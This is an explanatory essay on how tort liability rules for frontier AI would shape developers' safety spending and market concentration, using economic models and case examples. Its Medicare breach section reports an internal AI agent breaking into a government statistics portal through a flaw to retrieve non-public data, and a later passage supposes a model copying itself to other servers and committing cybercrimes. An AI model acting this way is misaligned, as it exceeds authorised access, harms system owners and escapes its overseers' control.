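# How liability for frontier AI would affect market concentration and safety

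## Who can be made to pay when an AI system causes harm?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives dangerous advice, wipes a company's files or breaks into a computer, liability rules determine whether the victim bears the loss or someone else must pay for it. Most of these rules belong to tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. They matter especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a handful of companies build these models and a very large number of businesses and people use them.

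Tort law already applies to those companies. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone in the United States owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. They owe it to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. How the duty applies to AI is much less settled. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

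### From developer to victim

A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and a user gives it tasks. One firm can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by training models and running ChatGPT on them. Other firms adjust models for special purposes or rent out the computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this spread of responsibility as one reason existing law may handle AI poorly. It adds that victims can rarely trace an injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk.

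MyCity, a chatbot that New York City offered to people starting businesses, is a simple example. It advised that owners could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written, as Farrar (2026) notes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* The city was the deployer, a café owner who asked about tips was the user, and a waiter who lost money because the owner followed the advice would be the victim. Farrar describes the work of three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who would treat AI systems much as medieval English law treated dogs. In their scheme MyCity is a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal with a known owner, and the city has to compensate anyone the chatbot harms.

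The waiter in this example is a bystander, someone who neither bought nor used the product that caused the harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024), analyses firms whose victims are strangers separately from firms whose victims are customers. The distinction matters because customers, unlike strangers, can compare products, refuse to buy, or bargain over who bears a loss. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, bases a proposal on that bargaining. An AI company might promise to cover a florist's losses generously and a hospital's much less, and in exchange for such contracts it would be shielded from tort claims.

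Under the essay's proposal, contracts could include compensation for third parties, but those third parties would not negotiate or sign them. One reader objected in the comments that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger. The objection has force for frontier AI because a model with internet access can reach the computers of people who have never dealt with its developer.

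### The rules a legislature or court can choose

Under negligence law, an injurer must pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but one whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail probably is not. Courts look to statutes, industry standards and expert opinion to decide what reasonable care required. Liability also depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes two defences a developer could raise. It could argue that an autonomous agent's conduct was too hard to predict, or that a user who "jailbroke" the model, bypassing its safeguards, broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues still expect many courts to hear claims over misuse, because AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it hard to call unforeseeable.

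Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Keeping a wild animal is the traditional example. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, used a similar example to explain responsibility for AI agents that had hacked other organisations. He said that an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. His comparison describes negligence, because it blames the owner for leaving the cage unlocked. Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay even if the cage had been properly locked. American courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities. Its scope varies across Europe. The Max Planck encyclopedia's entry on *Strict Liability* describes French law as applying it broadly, English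 law as far more reluctant to do so, and German law as somewhere in between.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, such as a hair dryer that gives its owner an electric shock. Only part of it is strict liability, though people often use that term for all of it. If the whole line of hair dryers has a bad design, American courts commonly weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. Product liability also may not cover software. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, courts most often held that software is not a "product" unless it comes inside a physical one.

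Lawmakers can also change how much an injurer owes, or whom a victim can pursue:

- A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages a party has to pay. Treaties limit what an international airline owes for a lost suitcase, so a passenger who packed undeclared jewellery bears most of that loss.
- Channelling places all liability for an accident on one party in a supply chain and frees the others. Imagine a law under which a building's owner alone answers for lift accidents. An injured tenant would know whom to sue, and the lift's manufacturer would owe the tenant nothing.
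- A safe harbour gives protection from some lawsuits in return for meeting a set standard. American copyright law has one for video-sharing sites: a site that promptly removes pirated films on notice, and meets certain other conditions, owes no damages for its users' uploads.
- No-fault compensation pays victims from a fund without proof that anyone was careless. Workers' compensation operates on this principle when a warehouse worker hurts his back lifting a box.

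More than one party is often to blame, sometimes including the victim. Many American states reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of fault, and some bar recovery if that share is more than half. This cut-off may influence how juries assign fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a 2026 study of how mock jurors divide fault when generative AI is involved, cites work by Best and Donohue finding that juries in states with the cut-off were less likely to put a victim's share above half than juries in states without one. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, which matters when another is judgment-proof, or unable to pay all the damages it owes.

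### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia in June 2026 shows how these choices apply to a real case. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. A flaw in the portal let the agent send instructions to the server through the public reporting page without an account or password.

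OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, and researchers mostly use the portal for aggregate figures. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable". Still, several parties could in principle have been made to pay.

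| Who might pay | Possible ground | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer | Negligence in preparing and testing the agent; strict liability, if the law treated such agents as abnormally dangerous | Give the agent the safeguards of the public models; test it in a sealed environment |
| OpenAI, as deployer and user | Negligence in running the agent on the open internet | Restrict the sites it could reach; monitor its actions as they happened |
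| Services Australia | Its own share of fault; privacy duties, if the agent had exposed personal records | Find and repair the flaw in the portal |
| An outside software supplier, if one built the portal | Breach of contract or product liability | Test the reporting page before delivery |
| Patients and taxpayers | No legal fault; they bear whatever nobody else pays | Very little |

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so a claimant would not have to work out which company in the supply chain was responsible. Services Australia was a bystander to which OpenAI had sold nothing, so product liability fits poorly and negligence is the more natural claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, argued in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that the company could easily have stopped such hacks by disconnecting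 the machine from the internet or supervising its agents properly. A civil claim would be weakest on damage, because the ordinary duty of care chiefly protects against physical injury and property damage, and the known losses here were mostly officials' time.

If the agent had taken patients' records, the patients would have faced another obstacle. Australia now has a statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy, but the law firm Sparke Helmore warns in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* that an individual may be unable to get evidence of what the AI company did or of its recklessness. Criminal law has a similar gap, because the computer offences require proof of intent and an AI agent is not a legal person. OpenAI has apologised and committed money to improving cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild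 trust* (2026). It made this commitment voluntarily, not under a court order.

In a worse breach, an agent might leak medical records and cause patients to lose A$100 million. If a court finds the developer 80% at fault and the agency 20%, and each pays its share, the developer owes A$80 million and the agency, which means the taxpayer, owes A$20 million. Channelling all liability to the developer raises its bill to A$100 million and removes the agency's financial reason to repair its portal. If the developer's liability is also capped at A$30 million, the patients bear the remaining A$70 million unless the public steps in. Under a safe harbour instead, a developer that had met the approved standard would owe nothing, the agency would still pay its A$20 million, and the patients would bear the other A$80 million. A no-fault fund could pay the patients in full and much sooner, but its effect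 on safety would depend on who paid into it and whether careless firms paid more.

### Safety, small firms and the victim's loss

A firm can make accidents rarer by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a motorist, who chooses whether to drive and at what speed. Speed is part of the care level, which is how much a party spends or does to make an accident less likely or less severe. Whether and how often to drive is the activity level, which is how much of the risky activity a party carries on, whatever care it takes. For an AI developer, testing a model and monitoring its agents are care, while the number of agents it sends onto the internet is activity. Walsh's two remedies differ in this way. Supervision is more care, while disconnecting an agent whose job is online research reduces activity, because the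 agent can do very little research without a connection.

The case for liability is that the prospect of paying damages can push a firm in both directions. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that one company's careless practices may weaken its rivals' incentives to be responsible, and that tort law can counteract this. But some of the costs of safety tests, lawyers and insurance do not shrink in proportion to a firm's sales. A company with a thousand customers may need much the same legal advice as one with a million. Liability could therefore burden small developers most, and some might leave the market or never enter it.

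Economists measure the result as concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales, usually with the Herfindahl index. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Five developers with 20% each give 5 × 20², or 2,000. If three leave and the other two split the market equally, the index rises to 5,000. A monopoly scores 10,000.

Relief from liability might keep those three firms in business. Hyperdimensional argues that innovative technologies in the United States have very often been those with limited exposure to lawsuits, and that unrestricted liability poses an enormous risk to AI. Tucker reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI labs, which would be the largest form of relief and which he said the labs were asking for. Even with relief, someone still bears the loss from an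 accident. A safe harbour that kept all five developers in the market would hold the index at 2,000, but the patients in the example would still be A$80 million short.

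## How does liability change what a firm spends on safety?

In the standard economic model of accidents, a firm weighs the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent. Shavell illustrates this trade-off in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* with an accident that would cost its victims 100. Without precautions, the accident has a 15% chance of occurring, so the expected loss (the average over many repetitions) is 15. Spending 3 on precautions lowers the chance to 10%, which brings the combined cost of precautions and expected harm to 13. Spending 6 lowers the chance to 8% but raises the combined cost to 14. Economists call spending 3 the efficient level of care, although spending 6 would mean fewer accidents.

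More generally, a firm spends x on safety, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident would do harm H. The efficient x makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x)H

At that point, one more dollar of safety spending prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm that faces no liability bears the cost of safety but not of the harm, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing on safety.

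Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its safety measures and the expected harm from accidents. Its costs therefore equal society's, and it minimizes them by choosing the efficient level of safety spending. A negligence rule leads to the same level, provided courts set the standard of care there. In Shavell's example, a firm that takes no precautions expects to pay 15 in damages. If it spends 3 and meets the standard, it owes nothing for any accident that still happens, so its total cost is 3. Spending 6 would not reduce its liability any further.

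Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how large the loss was. Under negligence, it must also work out what the firm did and what it should have done, which requires knowing what each precaution would have cost and achieved. Courts tend to leave out precautions they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A court could probably establish whether an AI developer's staff tested a model's hacking ability before release, but how attentively they read the results would be much harder to prove. Strict liability gives the developer a reason both to test well and to read the results carefully.

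When victims can also prevent accidents, strict liability gives them less reason to do so. Full compensation would weaken Services Australia's incentive to repair its portal, as channelling would. Under Shavell's solution, the injurer does not pay if the victim was careless.

### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer's AI system could cause an accident costing $100 billion. The chance of that accident in any year is p(x) = 0.02 × e^(−x/100), where x is annual safety spending in millions of dollars. With no spending the chance is 2%, and every extra $69 million or so halves it. These figures are illustrative.

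With no precautions, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. The first $1 million of safety spending prevents about $20 million of it, and each additional million prevents less. The efficient amount is about $300 million a year, which reduces the risk to 0.1%. That leaves $100 million of expected harm, for a total cost of $400 million. A developer that can pay for the whole accident will spend the $300 million under either rule.

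The rules differ over the remaining $100 million. Under strict liability the developer pays it, on average, but under negligence a developer that has met the standard does not. Suppose the system is worth $350 million a year before any of these costs. Under negligence the developer keeps running it, because it makes $50 million after paying the $300 million safety bill. Under strict liability it faces the full $400 million and shuts the system down. Only strict liability therefore corrects the developer's activity level as well as its care. This assumes that the $350 million includes everyone's gains. If other people benefit from the system without paying for it, strict liability could shut down a system that was worth running.

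Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used taxis to show how liability affects the amount of a risky activity. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. If the drivers owe nothing for those accidents, fares are too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of the injuries, so demand falls. But pedestrians also decide how much to walk, and Shavell proved that no rule based on care and losses can get both sides' activity right, because each side would have to bear the entire loss.

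### Firms that cannot pay

So far the developer has had enough money to pay for the accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when an injurer does not. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either takes everything they have. If a firm's assets are W, the most it can lose is the smaller of W and H. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the cost that such an injurer minimises under strict liability as

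x + p(x) · min(W, H)

The harm to victims is still H, but the firm now bases its decision on a smaller number. The table applies the formula to the $100 billion accident, with the negligence standard set at the efficient level of $300 million.

| Firm's assets | Yearly safety spending and risk under strict liability | Yearly safety spending and risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or more | $300 million (0.1%) | $300 million (0.1%) |
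| $50 billion | $230 million (0.2%) | $300 million (0.1%) |
| $20 billion | $139 million (0.5%) | $139 million (0.5%) |
| $1 billion | Nothing (2%) | Nothing (2%) |

The firm worth $1 billion spends nothing on precautions. Its first $1 million would cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, saving society $20 million but the firm only $200,000. In this example, any firm worth less than $5 billion would also spend nothing.

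Negligence does better in the middle of the table because a firm that meets the standard owes no damages. The $50 billion firm can meet it by spending $300 million. Its best alternative is to spend $230 million on safety and expect to pay $100 million in damages, for a total of $330 million. For the $20 billion firm, the alternative costs only $239 million in total, so it doesn't meet the standard. Firms start to meet the standard at about $37 billion. Shavell found more generally that the problem is milder under negligence, but that very poor injurers are careless under both rules.

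Limited assets also distort the decision whether to run the system. The $1 billion firm's expected liability is $20 million a year, so a system that earns it $21 million looks profitable to the firm, even though everyone else's expected loss is about $2 billion. Shavell's example was an electricity company with only $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

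A legal cap on damages affects a firm's safety spending in the same way as low wealth. If the law limits liability to $20 billion, a firm worth $1 trillion will spend the same $139 million on safety as a firm worth $20 billion. The size of the effect depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, any cap below $100 billion reduces safety spending in the example. Under a well-set negligence standard, a rich developer would still spend the full $300 million with a cap of $40 billion.

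### When limited assets make safety cheaper

Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that a firm at risk of bankruptcy can also spend too much on safety. Shavell's formula applies to care that takes effort rather than money, such as a driver's attention. A company usually has to buy its precautions. If an accident would take everything the company owns, any money it hadn't spent on safety would go to the victims anyway.

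In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) show that a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, because the firm would have lost that dollar to damages anyway if an accident happened. When the probability is 40%, the dollar costs the firm 60 cents. A discount that large can outweigh the effect of the firm's limited exposure, and the firm may then spend more than the efficient amount on care.

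The discount almost disappears for a rare disaster. The $20 billion firm has a 0.5% risk, so a dollar of care costs it 99.5 cents, and adding Beard's correction to the example changes its safety spending by less than $1 million. Trout (2025) also notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the subsidy applies to precautions that make an accident less likely, but not to those that make it less severe. Beard's point matters for frequent accidents, but it does little to reduce the concern about a poorly funded developer whose system has a small chance of causing an enormous loss.

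### Moving the danger to a smaller firm

If having few assets shelters a firm from liability, a large company has a reason to hand its most dangerous work to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in the United States between 1967 and 1980, while liability law was changing. They focused on hazards that take years to appear, such as illness from chemical exposure at work. A separate company with few assets might do the risky work and close before anyone falls ill.

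Ringleb and Wiggins used regression analysis to study the entry of small firms across the economy. They linked changes in liability to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and saw this as a sign that companies were divesting dangerous work. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because small corporations can form for many reasons and counting them does not show whether more workers got hurt.

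*Accidents Waiting to Happen* measures safety more directly. It compares unintended releases of pollution across American states and over time, as some states made polluters strictly liable under their own versions of the federal Superfund clean-up law. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, but only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record influenced its choice of liability rule. The effects varied with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. This fits the theory about care better than the idea that many new small companies formed.

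### What happened when Texas drillers had to post bonds

The best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from oil and gas. Operators are supposed to plug their wells when they run dry, but a bankrupt operator can leave the cost to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee against such costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses this law to measure what happens when firms can avoid less of their liability through bankruptcy.

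The requirement took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each firm's annual licence came up for renewal. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them. Four-fifths of Texas operators were small, earning less than about $1.05 million a year.

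Before the requirement, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated, compared with about 0.025 afterward. Their total fell from roughly 16 abandoned wells a month to 3. Nearly all of the improvement came from the smallest 80% of firms, and the change among the largest 20% was too small to distinguish from zero. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by about 69%.

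The blowout figure is the least certain of these. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators and had to use statewide totals, which might reflect other changes in the oil industry. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana, which helps to remove such influences, gives a smaller fall of 51%. The other rules the Texas regulator adopted around that time were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the improvement.

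Texas became safer partly because different firms were doing the drilling, not only because firms took more care. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, explains that insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Boomhower estimates that output among the smallest 80% of drillers fell by about 5% as they became bonded, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Still, the safety gains appeared where the theory predicts, among firms with the least to lose, while large drillers with more at stake barely changed.

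Bonds have not ended the problem across the industry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much after a sale, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. This is close to the behaviour that Ringleb and Wiggins suspected, and here the hazard can be observed directly in the unplugged wells.

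A firm's inability to pay can weaken regulation as well as lawsuits. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes companies whose clean-up obligations are so large that regulators decline to enforce the law against them. The regulators seem to fear that enforcement would force a company into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for cleaning up its wells and mines.

### Why customers need less protection than bystanders

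Most people who live near an abandoned well never bought oil from its operator. Customers can shop around, and they compare what Shavell calls "full" prices, the market price plus the losses they expect to suffer.

Suppose one AI coding assistant costs $20 a month and does an average of $5 of damage to its user's files. A safer rival costs $22 and does $1 of damage. A well-informed user compares $25 with $23 and buys the safer product, even if neither seller is liable. If the damage instead falls on strangers' computers, the user compares $20 with $22 and buys the more dangerous product. Strict liability would push the prices to $25 and $23, so the user would again have a reason to choose the safer one.

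Customers can reward safer firms only to the extent that they can tell which firms are safer. In another of Shavell's examples, diners know the average risk of food poisoning but not which restaurants are cleaner. A restaurant therefore cannot charge more for better hygiene, and without liability it has little reason to spend more on it. AI buyers may have a similar problem. They will soon notice if an assistant writes bad code, but they may not know which company's agent is more likely to make a rare mistake, such as deleting a database once in ten thousand tasks. Strict liability would protect them regardless of what they believed about the risk, at least for losses that money can compensate.

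Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, reviewed the later economic research and found that liability has mixed effects on how safe products are for their buyers. Reputation can make up for some of the information buyers lack, and in some studies more liability made little or no difference. The case for liability is clearer for large accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it, then commits several major cybercrimes. An insurer has a commercial interest in such risks, but the reasoning does not depend on insurance. A model in testing has no buyers who could switch to a safer rival, and neither did the agent behind the Medicare breach.

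## When does liability leave fewer firms in a market?

The damages a firm can expect to owe under liability grow with its sales. If each customer's use of a product causes an average of $5 of harm a year, a firm can expect to owe $5 per customer whether it has 10,000 customers or a million. Legal defence, safety testing and insurers' minimum premiums depend much less on sales. If these cost each firm $3 million a year, the smaller firm has to recover $300 from every customer and the larger one only $3.

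Only the fixed costs of liability give a large firm a direct advantage. In practice, these are hard to separate from costs that grow with the firm. A firm with more customers attracts more lawsuits, but it can often use the same experts and documents to defend against many of them.

### How many firms can cover their costs

Economists often study entry with a model of quantity competition, in which identical firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Sun (2016), in *Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes, works through a simple version. The price is a − Q, where Q is total output. Each firm pays c for every unit it makes, plus a fixed cost F. With n firms in the market, each makes (a − c)/(n + 1) units and earns that same amount above c on each unit, so its profit before fixed costs is the square of that number. Firms enter until this profit only just covers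 F, which gives

n = (a − c)/√F − 1

If a − c is 12 and F is 4, five firms survive. Each makes 2 units and earns 2 on each, which just covers its fixed cost.

Now suppose new legal and testing costs raise F to 9. If all five firms stayed, each would lose 5. After two leave, the remaining three each make 3 units, earn 3 per unit, and break even again.

If F instead stays at 4 and each firm pays 2 in damages for every unit it sells, c rises by 2, so a − c falls to 10 and four firms survive. Each still makes 2 units, so the survivors are no larger than before. The market has shrunk, but small firms are no less able to compete in it.

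The result also depends on who receives the damages. If customers receive them and value the compensation at 2 per unit, they will pay 2 more for the product. Then a rises by as much as c, and all five firms stay in the market. If bystanders receive the damages, customers have no such reason to pay more.

| Case | Firms | Units per firm | Price | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 5 | 2 | c + 2 | 2,000 |
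| Fixed cost rises from 4 to 9 | 3 | 3 | c + 3 | 3,333 |
| Damages of 2 per unit, which buyers do not value | 4 | 2 | c + 4 | 2,500 |
| Damages of 2 per unit, which buyers value in full | 5 | 2 | c + 4 | 2,000 |

*In the price column, c is the cost per unit before damages.*

Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so all four of these markets qualify.

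The effect of fixed costs holds beyond this example. Corchón and Fradera prove in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* that, for a broad class of demand and cost curves, a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or total output and never makes a surviving firm smaller. They find no such general rule for costs that rise with output.

The number of firms left also depends on how they compete. Sun shows that if firms sell identical products and compete only on price, they drive the price down until none can recover a fixed cost, and only one firm remains. Quantity competition better describes firms that must build capacity before they set prices. This fits AI developers reasonably well, since they need to secure computing power before they can sell much.

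Fewer firms can also be an improvement, because a new entrant takes some of its sales from existing firms and duplicates their fixed costs. In the example with no liability, five firms enter, but the combined gains to buyers and firms would be highest with two. However, the model leaves out variety and invention, which are two of the main reasons to want more competitors.

### When damages rise faster than sales

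The harm from an accident may not be proportional to a firm's output. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, studied competitive firms that can always pay their damages. In his example, an accident at a firm with output y does harm of b + βy². The term b is the same for a firm of any size, and βy² grows faster than output.

Each firm's output settles at √(b/β). If b quadruples, each firm's output doubles and fewer firms survive. If β quadruples, each firm's output halves, and more firms survive unless higher prices cut total sales by half or more.

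Liability for all the harm a fault causes might give a supplier of hospital software a reason to stay small. If a fault shuts down one hospital, its neighbour can take the patients. But if both hospitals use the same software and shut down together, the harm could more than double.

Hamilton's result could also explain the small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins found entering hazardous sectors. Liability could have attracted these firms even if no large company was divesting risky work and every entrant could pay damages in full.

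### How firms with few assets undercut their rivals

A firm that cannot pay its damages in full has a cost advantage over one that can. Suppose a chemical plant worth $10 million has a 1% chance each year of a leak that does $100 million of harm to its neighbours. A company that owns one plant and nothing else can lose at most $10 million, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year. A company with 20 plants has enough assets to pay for the whole leak, so it expects to pay $1 million a year for each plant. If the plants otherwise cost the same to run, the small company can undercut the large one by up to $900,000 a year per plant.

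Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) prove in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that if larger firms have no cost advantage in production or accident prevention, imposing liability on a competitive industry leaves only the smallest firms, none of which can pay for a major accident.

The result can reverse if large firms are better at preventing accidents. Suppose the large company has better engineers and inspections, so the same safety spending per plant reduces the chance of a leak to 0.05%. Its expected damages fall to $50,000 per plant, half of what the small company expects to pay. More generally, for liability to favour large firms however severe the accidents are, doubling a firm's size must at least halve the accident rate at each plant. A large firm then has no more accidents in total than a small one and can spread the cost of each over more sales.

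Few chemical companies are likely to meet that condition. An AI developer might, because fixing a dangerous flaw in a model can protect all the model's users at once. But a flaw the developer misses also exposes all of them to harm, so a large developer's accidents could be rarer but more severe.

Oil shipping shows some ways firms try to escape liability. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues recount that Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced cuts to American shipments in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it arrived, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Because that comparison starts ten years before the law, it doesn't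 show how much of the increase the law caused.

Better evidence comes from a US Supreme Court decision that strengthened some parent companies' protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with subsidiaries whose parents did not. Stronger protection raised the subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. They seem to have invested less in pollution control, with little sign that they produced more. A parent that is protected from its subsidiaries' liabilities can therefore make its operations more dangerous without any new competitor entering the market.

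Lawmakers can remove the advantage of having few assets by requiring bonds or insurance, but this favours larger firms. Boomhower found that some of the production Texas lost from small drillers after it required bonds was expensive to extract and may have cost society more than it was worth, in which case losing it was partly a benefit of the policy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that wealth will become an advantage in AI too, because once firms have to pay for the failures of AI agents, their success will depend partly on having enough capital to absorb the losses.

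### Does competition change how safe products are?

In the traditional economic model, which Shavell developed, the number of competitors has no effect on safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, explain why. At safety level x, a unit costs c(x) to make and does its buyer an average of h(x) in harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays h(x). Without liability, a buyer who knows the risk offers h(x) less for the product. Either way the firm bears the whole of

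c(x) + h(x)

on each unit, and it earns most by choosing the x that makes this sum as small as possible. A monopolist does the same. It sells too few units at too high a price, but each unit is as safe as a competitive firm's.

The safer coding assistant in the earlier example costs $2 more a month and prevents $4 of damage, so selling it creates an extra $2 of value whether the seller has four rivals or none.

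Daughety and Reinganum call this result "policy separability". It means that competition authorities can judge a merger without considering liability rules, and courts can assign liability without considering how many competitors the defendant has.

If the harm falls on bystanders, the firm bears h(x) only under strict liability. The number of rivals still makes no difference to safety, because without liability a competitive firm has no more reason than a monopolist to reduce the harm.

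#### Safety research before the first sale

The traditional model assumes that the cost of safety grows with sales, like the cost of fitting a guard to every saw, but a firm pays for safety research before it sells anything. In a model by Daughety and Reinganum, firms choose their safety investment first and their output afterwards. When there are more firms in the market, each produces less, so it has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of research and invests less.

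In the entry example, with a − c still at 12 and the number of firms fixed, a research project that reduced one firm's expected damages by 0.1 per unit would raise that firm's profit by about 0.34 in a market of five firms and by about 0.46 in a market of three. If the project cost 0.4, only a firm in the smaller market would gain by paying for it.

Those gains include sales taken from rivals, which economists call business stealing. A safer product has lower expected damages, or buyers will pay more for it, so the firm sells more and its competitors cut back. This effect is small when products are poor substitutes, and making them slightly more alike reduces safety investment because buyers will pay less for each one. Once products are close substitutes, business stealing is the larger effect, so making them more alike increases investment. With three or more firms, it can push safety spending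 above the level that is best for society, because part of each firm's gain in sales is a loss to its rivals.

Trout points out that spillovers weaken this incentive. If rivals can copy a developer's safety research, the developer pays for it but gains little or no advantage over them. Trout expects large spillovers in frontier AI, where much safety research also has high upfront costs. Together, the spillovers and upfront costs give competing developers a reason to underinvest. In the AI supply chain modeled in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the model provider liable directly encourages safety spending but also reduces the profits available to pay for it.

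#### Reputation and harm that builds up

Buyers often learn about safety only after something goes wrong. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, study firms that invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns less, so more liability is needed to keep firms careful. When more firms compete, each has less to gain from a good reputation, but because it sells less, it also saves less by neglecting safety. Chen and Hua find that as the number of competitors grows, the best amount of liability can rise over one range and fall over another. They also find that partial liability can be better than full liability when customers' own care matters.

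Some harms also accumulate with use, as when a person absorbs mercury from several kinds of fish. If the harm depends on total exposure, buying from more suppliers does not spread the risk. Daughety and Reinganum show that when production also has fixed costs, a single supplier with a regulated price can be better for society than several competing suppliers.

Van 't Veld and colleagues show that market concentration never completely solves the judgment-proof problem, even though a monopolist usually has more assets to lose than a competitive firm. In their model, a firm with market power always takes too little care or charges too high a price.

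### What to measure in real markets

Studies of liability should record entry and exit separately, along with each firm's size, assets and owners. Ten small companies that appear after a change in the law might be new competitors, parts of an existing company, or judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for the accidents they cause. Ownership records show which ones belong to an existing company, and the Herfindahl index should count those as part of their parent. Comparing a firm's assets and insurance with the damage it could do shows whether it is likely to be judgment-proof.

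A price rise makes customers worse off only if it exceeds the value of any new compensation they receive. In the entry example, the price rises by 1 when fixed costs increase and by 2 when firms must compensate their customers. Only the increase in fixed costs makes customers worse off, because compensation makes up for the larger price rise.

High profits do not prove that liability, or anything else, is keeping competitors out, so they are a poor substitute for data on entry. Corchón and Fradera find, in one version of their model, that profits above the normal return can reach about 10% of fixed costs even with 20 firms and free entry. Their formula gives 44% for five firms.

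Counts of firms also don't show when a company stays in business but withdraws a risky product or abandons one before launch. Researchers can count launches and withdrawals, and sometimes find abandoned projects in patent filings or trial registers. They also need to know what effects these products would have had, since some might have done more harm than good.

Measuring how liability affects accidents requires both the total number of accidents and the rate per unit of use. If the total falls but the rate does not, people are probably just using the product less. If the rate falls, firms may have become more careful, or the most dangerous ones may have left the market. Following the same firms before and after the law changes helps tell these explanations apart.

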